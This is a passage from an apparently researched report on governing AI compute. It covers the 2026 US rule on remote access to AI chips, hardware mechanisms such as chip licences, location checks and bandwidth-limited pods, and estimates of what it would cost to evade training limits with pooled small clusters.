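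A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of smuggling from these countries higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

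### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS has used TPP since its 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. Reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

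The higher of the H100's two advertised speeds assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Using that speed would double the chip's score and halve the threshold to 380 chips. BIS avoids this ambiguity by using the lower speed.

The table shows how long various training runs would take on 760 H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 760 H100s |
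|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| The 70-billion-parameter example | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| A model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| A model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10 and a half years |

A Chinese developer who stays below the threshold therefore can't train a frontier-sized model in a useful amount of time, but can still do a lot of other work. For instance, retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro on 305 million tokens would take less than five hours, even if the model used all its parameters for every token.

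TPP measures a rate, so the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer can rent the chips. Someone who used 700 H100s for three years could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without reaching the threshold. This is probably a minor weakness, since a model that takes three years to train will be out of date by the time it is finished.

The low threshold also makes violations hard to spot from outside. A cluster of 760 H100s draws less than a megawatt before cooling, which is too little to stand out on a satellite image, and in a large data centre it would be a small part of the total power use. Enforcement therefore has to rely on the operator's records.

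### When do separate sites count as one?

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold by giving a customer 500 H100s in each of four linked buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if a network lets them operate as a single system, with pooled resources, copies of the same data and work spread among them, and that a digital connection can be enough. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would have been two clusters under Biden's order, but a similar pair abroad would probably count as one under the new rule if it served a Chinese customer.

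It is less clear whether the definition covers independent owners who pool their machines. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the definition doesn't require a common owner. Machines that train one model with DiLoCo share a job and hold copies of the same weights, so an official could argue that they operate as a single system. The owners could reply that they haven't linked their facilities and only exchange files over the public internet about every 20 minutes. Most of the definition seems to describe a cloud company's own network, which favours the owners. The rule is too new for a court to have settled the point.

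The knowledge test also helps the owners, because someone who lends eight chips to a pool may not know how many others have joined or whether a Chinese company will benefit. The organiser is more likely to know both, but may never have exported, owned or transferred a chip.

Even if the definition covers pools, the biggest so far would have fallen below the threshold. At any one time, Covenant-72B used roughly the equivalent of twenty nodes with eight B200s each, which add up to about 5.8 million TPP, less than half the threshold. The rule also applies only to pools that supply computing power to companies from the listed countries. It does not limit a pool that an American start-up runs for itself, and a Chinese company can download the published model afterwards.

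### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can do much of the checking the rule requires without reading its customers' data. It can start as banks do, by asking for company registration documents and tracing who owns the customer. These identity checks matter most under the new rule, because the location of a customer's headquarters and its parent company determine whether the threshold applies.

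Billing records then show the size of the job. A cloud company charges for each hour that each chip is used. At peak speed, an H100 working on 16-bit numbers can do about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours. At the 2024 price of $5.60 per hour, that costs about $16 million. A customer who has paid less can't have trained such a model there, unless it used faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the minimum. In practice the run would cost two or three times the minimum, because chips rarely work at more than half their peak speed.

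A large bill doesn't prove that the customer trained a model, since it may have used the chips to answer users' questions. To tell the difference, the company renting out the chips can look at how they are used. Chips in a training run are under heavy load around the clock, exchange data with each other at regular intervals, and periodically save a copy of the model. Chips that answer users' questions are busier when people are awake and steadily send answers over the internet.

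A program called a workload classifier can learn these patterns from measurements such as power use, memory use and network traffic. One study reported 95% accuracy, but its users were cooperative. A customer trying to hide a training run could add fake traffic or pause the run at odd times. These tricks waste expensive chip time, so evasion would at least cost more.

An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when the classifier is looking for something rare. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 jobs, ten of them large training runs that customers have disguised, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will find nine or ten of the disguised runs but wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. The company would do better to first use billing records to identify the few customers with hundreds of chips, then run the classifier only on their jobs.

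None of these methods can reliably show what a model is for, so the company would still have to ask the customer or look at the data.

### Splitting the work between providers

Each cloud company sees only its own customers, so an obvious way around the rule is to split the work among several companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies. Each rental is below the threshold, but together they supply 55 million TPP, more than four times the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, the 3,500 chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 weeks.

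Splitting a training run this way used to be impractical. With low-communication training, each of the five sites could train its own copy of the model and exchange updates with the others over connections that data centres commonly have, with little loss of quality. Each cloud company might notice its customer sending large files at regular intervals, but many customers do that for ordinary reasons, such as backups.

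If the five sites counted as linked data centres, the arrangement would need a licence. But a cloud company that didn't know about the other four sites would not have the required knowledge, and it could honestly report that it had checked its customer and found the job too small. The developer would know about all five, but it is in China, where American officials have little power over it.

A government could detect developers that split their work among cloud companies by requiring those companies to report their larger customers to one office, which would add up the totals. The reporting threshold would have to be well below 760 H100s, or a developer could stay under that too. The office would also have to recognise when several companies belong to the same customer, since companies are cheap to set up. American banking law makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid a report, and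 a similar ban could at least deter companies from helping a developer split its work. The reporting system would have to include cloud companies in many countries to be of much use.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of the existing ban on sales. If a Chinese company can't buy a chip because it might train a model for weapons design or cyber-espionage, letting the company rent the chip defeats the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that improvements in cloud computing have made this kind of access increasingly possible. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

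The administration may also have been responding to a case in the news. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of sending Nvidia chips on to China, and Singapore has investigated whether it made false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia. The rule's data-centre licence addresses the renting, which was legal at the time, and its five-country licence addresses the suspected smuggling, which was already illegal.

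Companies have until January to file formal objections, but some of their concerns are already clear. Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would waste capacity, because operators couldn't use idle machines in one group to do the other group's work.

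The law firm also says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies remotely. This complaint seems fair, because BIS had said twice that providing cloud computing was outside its rules, and companies made long-term investments on that basis.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, that customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out. If the figure is right, the rule has changed behaviour within weeks, before any penalty. But a Chinese customer whose contract in Malaysia is cancelled may still get the computing power elsewhere. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China. That would be about 1.2 million chips at the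 power use of an H100 server.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. The rule would be weak against this approach because each site can answer users' questions independently with its own copy of the model. A developer could therefore rent from many small providers without linking their computers.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions BIS's capacity to enforce the rule and the choice of countries. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, but the customers may be thousands of miles away and can change overnight. The rule therefore loses some of the advantage of controlling a physical object, because officials must find out who is using the chips as well as where they are.

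The main penalty for an existing data centre is losing access to future chips. This is a serious threat to a company that wants to grow, but a weaker one to a company that already has enough chips for a few years. BIS can also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

Politics could weaken enforcement further. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule before. The Associated Press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. The same concern could delay other cases.

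### Has Congress passed a law?

Congress has not passed a law on remote access. The House of Representatives approved the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, the Associated Press still listed the bill as passed only by the House. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies instead on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote to control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology.

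The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, without having to base its case on the movement of a chip. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that foreign users would need a licence to reach controlled items through a cloud or similar network. The bill would also make it harder for a later administration to return to the 2009 opinion.

The difference could matter most inside the United States. The November rule applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. Biden's order would have made the cloud company report some such customers, but the bill could require the customer to get a licence first.

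## Can chips enforce limits on how they are used together?

An export licence controls who gets a chip, but after the sale officials depend largely on the owner's records. Researchers have proposed building some of the control into the chip, where it is harder for a user to remove than software. The chip could count its operations, slow down without a current licence, block fast connections to chips outside an approved group, or prove roughly where it is.

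### Counting operations

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that measure the operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the cheapest starting point but also the weakest, because Nvidia built them for debugging and someone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them.

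A counter that outsiders could trust would have to sign its results. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the procedure:

1. The chip creates two matching digital keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and the regulator gets the public one.
2. A protected part of the chip counts the operations.
3. The chip signs the total with its private key.
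4. The regulator uses the public key to confirm that the total came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

Counting operations would let a regulator check the totals that developers report, though it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. But a chip's total doesn't show what the chip was working on. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations a year, so 800 of them could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a year. Their counters would show the same totals if they had served 800 unrelated customers. The regulator would also have to know which chips worked together, and that is hard to tell when they are at different sites and rarely communicate.

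### Licences that expire

A chip could also need a digital licence that its owner has to keep renewing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that runs out after a set amount of computing. An H100 at 40% of peak speed would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its performance. At that rate, the 760 H100s that reach the November rule's threshold would do the work of about eight licensed ones.

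Renewable licences would make smuggled chips nearly useless, because the smuggler couldn't renew them. They would also work on scattered machines, since every chip needs its own licence, however slow its connections. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect better decentralised training to weaken licences less than it weakens limits on clusters. But the licensing office can refuse only the owners it has a reason to suspect. An owner with a clean record could renew every licence and then lend the chips to a forbidden training run.

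The basic technology exists. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock later, and the think tank CNAS (2024) notes that licences of this kind are already in commercial use. It adds that existing versions need to be made more secure before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent.

### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random message. The chip signs the message with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

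A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because signals travel about a third slower in fibre-optic cable, cables don't run straight, and the chip takes time to answer. Checks from several servers narrow down its location further. An owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the private key stays inside the chip.

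Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the method's effectiveness as high and think the government could introduce it within about a year. The method's main gap is that it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

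Location checks would also detect fake servers that can fool human inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which non-working replicas, with copied serial-number stickers, stood in for servers already sent to China. A replica has no private key, so it couldn't respond to the server running the check.

These checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. Nor would they limit how many chips work together. They could, however, help officials find the machines in a secret training run. Rahman points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that if most AI chips reported their locations, a large group that suddenly stopped reporting would be a warning sign.

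### The fixed set

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a more direct limit called the "fixed set". The manufacturer would assemble chips into pods, with fast links within each pod and only slow links to anything outside. If the chips detected an unauthorised change, such as an extra chip, they would stop working. The owner could run models on each pod but couldn't combine many pods into an ordinary training cluster.

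*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of around 128 chips, which is enough to run large models efficiently. Each pod's links to the outside would carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that copies of a model exchange in training.

A pod of that size could still train a model by itself. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s could do about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as it took to train Covenant-72B. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 23 such pods, so the fixed set restricts large runs but not medium-sized ones.

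Broken chips are a practical problem because the owner needs a way to replace them that can't also be used to add more. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a 128-chip pod would have a failure about every 16 days.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip has a digital identity and exchanges data only with other approved chips. A regulator could change how many chips an owner may connect. A developer with permission for a large run could then use the same hardware as everyone else.

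### How slow must the outside links be?

Rahman writes that the fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo-style training depends on, but that is true only if the outside links are slow enough. The RAND proposal restricts those links without cutting them, and Rahman's simulations show that low-communication training needs very little bandwidth.

Ansari reports that BIS asked for comments on the idea of limiting communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. That limit is 80 times the speed of the connections in Rahman's main scenario. At that speed, a Covenant-72B node could have sent its 2-gigabyte update in about two seconds. A fixed set with this limit would stop ordinary training across pods but do almost nothing against low-communication training.

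Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a much stricter limit of 1 megabyte per second by running several kinds of work on two linked machines with two A100s each. Using DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts far above the limit, which their monitor detected.

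| Limit or traffic | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Limit in the idea BIS asked about | 1,000 |
| Bursts from DiLoCo in the test | 150 to 200 |
| Connections in Rahman's main scenario | 12.5 |
| Average upload from a Covenant-72B node | 1.6 |
| Limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested | 1 |
| Answering text questions in the test | About 0.01 |

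They tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, without the heavy compression that Covenant-72B used. Even with that compression, their limit would have stretched the three-month Covenant run to more than six years, because a node would have needed 33 minutes to send each update and about nine hours to receive the other 16 that the validator typically accepted. The developers could have exchanged updates less often or compressed them further, but either change would have reduced the model's quality somewhat.

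Rahman's simulations also suggest that only a very tight limit on connection speed makes much difference. The hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run spread across many sites would cost about $13 million with connections of 1 gigabit per second and $31 million at 100 megabits. At 10 megabits, or 1.25 megabytes per second, it would cost $2.8 billion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the small experiments researchers have done.

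A limit this tight would also interfere with ordinary work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips running a large language model for the public would send and receive about 1.4 megabytes per second, which is over the limit. Image generation reached 0.7 megabytes per second in their small test, with only one request every two seconds. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit too, so a regulator would have to allow exceptions.

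*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, which could reduce the conflict. A Covenant-72B node received about 25 megabytes per second on average because it needed the other nodes' updates, whereas a machine that answers text questions receives very little. A regulator could therefore restrict incoming data tightly and leave more room for outgoing answers. This would suit text and image services better than those that analyse users' videos.

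The fixed set could therefore block today's low-communication training, but only with limits about a thousand times stricter than the BIS figure. Developers keep reducing the traffic they need, and a limit fixed in hardware cannot be tightened to match. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects modest near-term benefits but calls the long-term value increasingly questionable for this reason.

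### Tools for verifying what chips are doing

A data centre could limit traffic with its existing network equipment instead of waiting for new chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a basic monitor and limiter in a couple of weeks. But their prototype runs on the owner's machines and they call it "trivially spoofable", so it couldn't catch a dishonest company, though it would help an honest one prove its claims.

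The company Lucid Computing proposes a similar arrangement for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Data centres would divide their machines into pods just large enough to serve models of an agreed maximum size, and would limit the pods' memory, storage and outside connections. The proposal covers only declared data centres, so inspectors would still have to find any secret ones.

Others have built prototypes of network taps, which copy the messages that enter and leave a group of chips. An inspector could rerun a sample of the recorded questions on trusted machines and check that the answers match. This would be much stronger evidence than a traffic total, but the inspector would have to handle users' messages and the company's model securely.

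Other proposals would check training after the fact. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector could rerun a few short sections of the training and check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. Ansari rates this as needing more research, partly because nobody has a version that is both provably secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

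All these tools are easier to use on pretraining than on reinforcement learning, because in reinforcement learning the model produces attempts at problems, which looks much like answering users' questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether traffic limits would stop reinforcement learning.

### How soon the chips could be ready

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and sorted them by readiness. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. The table lists the main examples.

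| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, export controls, on-site inspections |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, network limits in data centres |
| Needs research | Counting operations securely, licences that the chip enforces, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Connection limits built into chips, control of a training run shared among several parties |

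Most of the controls that would limit what a chip can do are in the bottom two rows. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and build into chips, and another four years to spread widely. If work started at the end of 2026, they would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is much too late for a limit that starts in 2027, such as the one Dean and Larsen propose.

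The delay also matters because governments can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage fades by about 2032, just as the first controls become common. In the optimistic scenario, it lasts until about 2036.

Most of these controls won't work on chips that companies have already sold, because nobody can add a new circuit to a finished chip. A software update might give H100s a basic form of licensing, since they already check that their firmware carries a valid signature. But the owner would have to install the update, and someone with physical access could still attack the chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore proposes on-chip location tracking for the next generation, and proposes that governments find existing stockpiles by other means.

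Those stockpiles are large. If about 1.2 million restricted chips have already reached China, as SemiAnalysis's power estimate implies, they could do roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Rules that apply only to new chips would not affect any of that capacity before the existing chips wore out or became obsolete.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its chips for a particular purpose. In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, the company released the GeForce RTX 3060, a card that detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half without slowing games. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the program through which a computer controls the card) checked each other so that users couldn't remove the limit.

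In March Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit by publishing a test driver that contained code meant for internal use. Some owners of the RTX 3060 found that their cards mined at full speed with it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

The company added a limiter to new versions of several other cards from May 2021. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed within months, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September. In October users reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied the limit.

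The limiter did slow miners down for a while, which may have been enough for Nvidia, since it only wanted to make the cards less attractive to them. A government trying to prevent a dangerous training run would need something more reliable, and its opponents could be far richer than hobby miners. But Nvidia's limiter depended heavily on software and had to recognise one kind of calculation among many. A licence check or a limit on connections wouldn't have to recognise what the chip was calculating, and designers could build more of either mechanism into hardware.

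### Bills in Congress and Nvidia's location software

Location checks have the most political support in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

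Rahman reports that the Senate has passed a related bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report smuggling. This approach would work with chips already in use because it needs no new hardware.

Nvidia announced its own optional monitoring software in December 2025. Customers can use it to track their chips, including their rough location, which it estimates partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. This helps a law-abiding cloud company show that it still has its chips, but a smuggler would not install it. To catch smugglers, the government would have to make the check compulsory and treat a chip's failure to report as a reason to investigate.

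*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends staggered deadlines, since location checks can use features that advanced chips already have, while other controls may need years of research. This seems sensible, because a law that demanded secure counters or fixed sets immediately would require something no company can yet sell.

### Security holes, privacy and foreign customers

Security researcher Chris Rohlf doubts that these controls could withstand a hostile government. Rohlf (2024) argues that the effort needed for an attack should ideally rise with the number of chips. If an attacker has to take each chip apart in a laboratory, defeating 10,000 chips takes about 10,000 times as much effort as defeating one. But if all the chips share a software flaw, the attacker has to find it only once. Nvidia's accidental driver release had a similar effect, because one file worked on many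 cards.

Ansari replies that the controls don't have to be perfect. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will usually comply if cheating costs more. A state with its own chip laboratories could defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but it would struggle to tamper with thousands by hand, and inspectors could find the marks this left. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals that show tampering. This reply works well for physical attacks but less well for a flaw that many chips share, since exploiting it may leave no marks.

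Rohlf also argues that the controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because an adversary will buy the ones that don't. That overstates the case, since a shortage of unrestricted chips would still make a large run slower and more expensive. But the objection will get stronger as China makes more of its own chips.

Owners also worry about privacy, although the simpler controls need little information about their work. A location check can reveal only which country a chip is in, and a traffic limit works on encrypted messages because it measures only their volume. Network taps and detailed proofs of training reveal much more, so they require secure facilities and strict rules on who sees the results.

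Foreign customers may be the hardest to satisfy, because a country that buys chips with expiring licences gives the licence issuer the power to shut down computers in its hospitals and companies. Suspicion alone can harm sales. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or back doors.

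In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) try to address this by sharing control. Anyone could inspect the designs, and a licence could require approval from a majority of a group of governments, so no single country could shut off another's chips. But a government that expected to be outvoted would still have good reason to refuse the arrangement, and countries would have to agree on the group before anyone made the chips.

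Buyers could also face fewer export restrictions in return. A second CNAS report (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that the United States would have less reason to cut off supply to countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries if location checks could show that chips had stayed there. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil now needs a licence for every advanced chip unless it qualifies for an exemption, so fewer restrictions could be worth the loss of some independence.

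## Can rules reach small clusters pooled over the internet?

Chips that limit their own connections are unlikely to be common before the 2030s, so for now a government could restrict small clusters only by finding out who owns them and what they run. This is hardest when a developer spreads one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. One group of researchers has drafted a treaty strict enough to cover such sites, and one of their colleagues has estimated the cost of violating it.

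### The strictest proposal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, give the full text of a proposed treaty. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) safe before building it. The treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. The United States and China would run it jointly, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff.

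| Activity | Treaty rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Registration, and a move to a monitored site |

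The treaty's ban on training starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so nobody could stop people from using them, and the treaty is meant only to prevent large modifications to them.

The limit of 16 H100s per cluster follows from the limits on training. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect officials to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult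 to find.

On paper, a developer couldn't escape the treaty by splitting up a cluster. The treaty's definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the network, so a pool that trained one model over the internet would count as a single cluster. That definition is clearer than the November 2026 export rule, which leaves it uncertain whether pools with many owners are covered. The practical problem is finding unregistered pools.

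Developers would submit their code and data before each training run in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because limits on compute would otherwise not last. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in two and a half years one H100 will be able to do what takes 16 today. Home computers would eventually matter too, but Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

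They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They propose building up to one in stages, starting with measures that help governments trust each other.

### What it would cost to break the limits

In May 2026 Rahman, who works at the same institute, published a simulation of a developer who trains a model on many unregistered clusters. Each cluster stays within 16 H100-equivalents and has an ordinary internet connection. The simulation estimates how much hardware the developer would have to buy to exceed the thresholds set by the treaty, the European Union and California.

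| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

In the two larger cases, the figures in the last column are below the threshold partly because the copies of the model drift apart and compression adds errors. A small cluster also has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

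In the largest case, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Drift and compression make these equivalent to 10²⁶ operations in one data centre, and the mismatch between the size of the model and the amount of text lowers the equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵. The developer would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but have a model that an ordinary data centre could produce with a fifth as many.

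The third case costs more than 120 times as much as the second but provides only about three times the useful compute. At Rahman's prices, $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could do nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, about 180 times the useful compute of the scattered run. Anyone who could legally put the chips in one place would therefore do so.

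### How reliable are these estimates?

The simulation's efficiency figures come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind, used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman warns that the exact figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that more cautious assumptions about compression would roughly halve the useful compute in some of the biggest pools.

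Rahman treats Covenant-72B as support for the simulation. But the reported timings suggest that Covenant-72B's nodes had links eight times faster than its developers stated. If so, the run is weaker evidence about training over ordinary internet connections.

Finding enough text would be another problem. Rahman says the largest cases need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have been able to collect from the open web. By the 6ND formula, the 10²⁶ case, with a 180-billion-parameter model, would need more than 200 trillion tokens. The developer would have to reuse the same text many times, and the simulation doesn't account for the loss of quality this would cause.

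The estimates also assume that the developer can train for about two years. Rahman bases the limit on a run's useful length on the speed of progress. When chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a long run falls behind one that starts later with better tools. A two-year run makes sense if the treaty has slowed progress, but at today's pace Rahman's limit is about four and a half months.

This matters for the European and Californian thresholds, which already apply without a treaty. To pass them in four and a half months, the developer would need more than five times as much hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ would cost at least $165 million instead of $31 million, and probably more because bigger pools are less efficient.

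Few developers would have a reason to spend $3.8 billion this way. Neither the European nor the Californian law bans training above its threshold, and a company has to reveal its model anyway to sell it. Rahman agrees that the extra costs are unattractive at present, but thinks developers might pay them if the rules were stricter. Independent groups would struggle to raise the money. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, about 4% of the $3.8 billion.

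The $1.6 million estimate for the treaty's threshold is the most believable of the three, because the training run would use only a few times the compute of Covenant-72B, need few copies of the model and lose little efficiency. Developers could therefore probably break the treaty's training limit with a few dozen chips if nobody found them, but secretly training a frontier model this way looks very difficult.

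### Possible countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
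| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limit on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Caps on internet speed would have to be below what ordinary households already get. The average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, and the simulated clusters need less than 40. Internet providers also have too many customers to check who has bought a faster line. Monitoring traffic would be less intrusive, but most traffic is encrypted, so officials would see only how much data was moving and where it went.

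A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, when it changes hands and when its owner scraps it. A registry suits pooled clusters because a pool is less efficient than a data centre and so needs more chips. The treaty's version would give governments 120 days to list their clusters and require them to update the list at least every 90 days. Governments would also need approval to move AI chips, and owners couldn't destroy chips without a witness.

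Location checks would make the registry much stronger, but they don't work on many of the chips already in use. A developer could combine those older chips with newer registered ones, so the registry would take years to become reliable.

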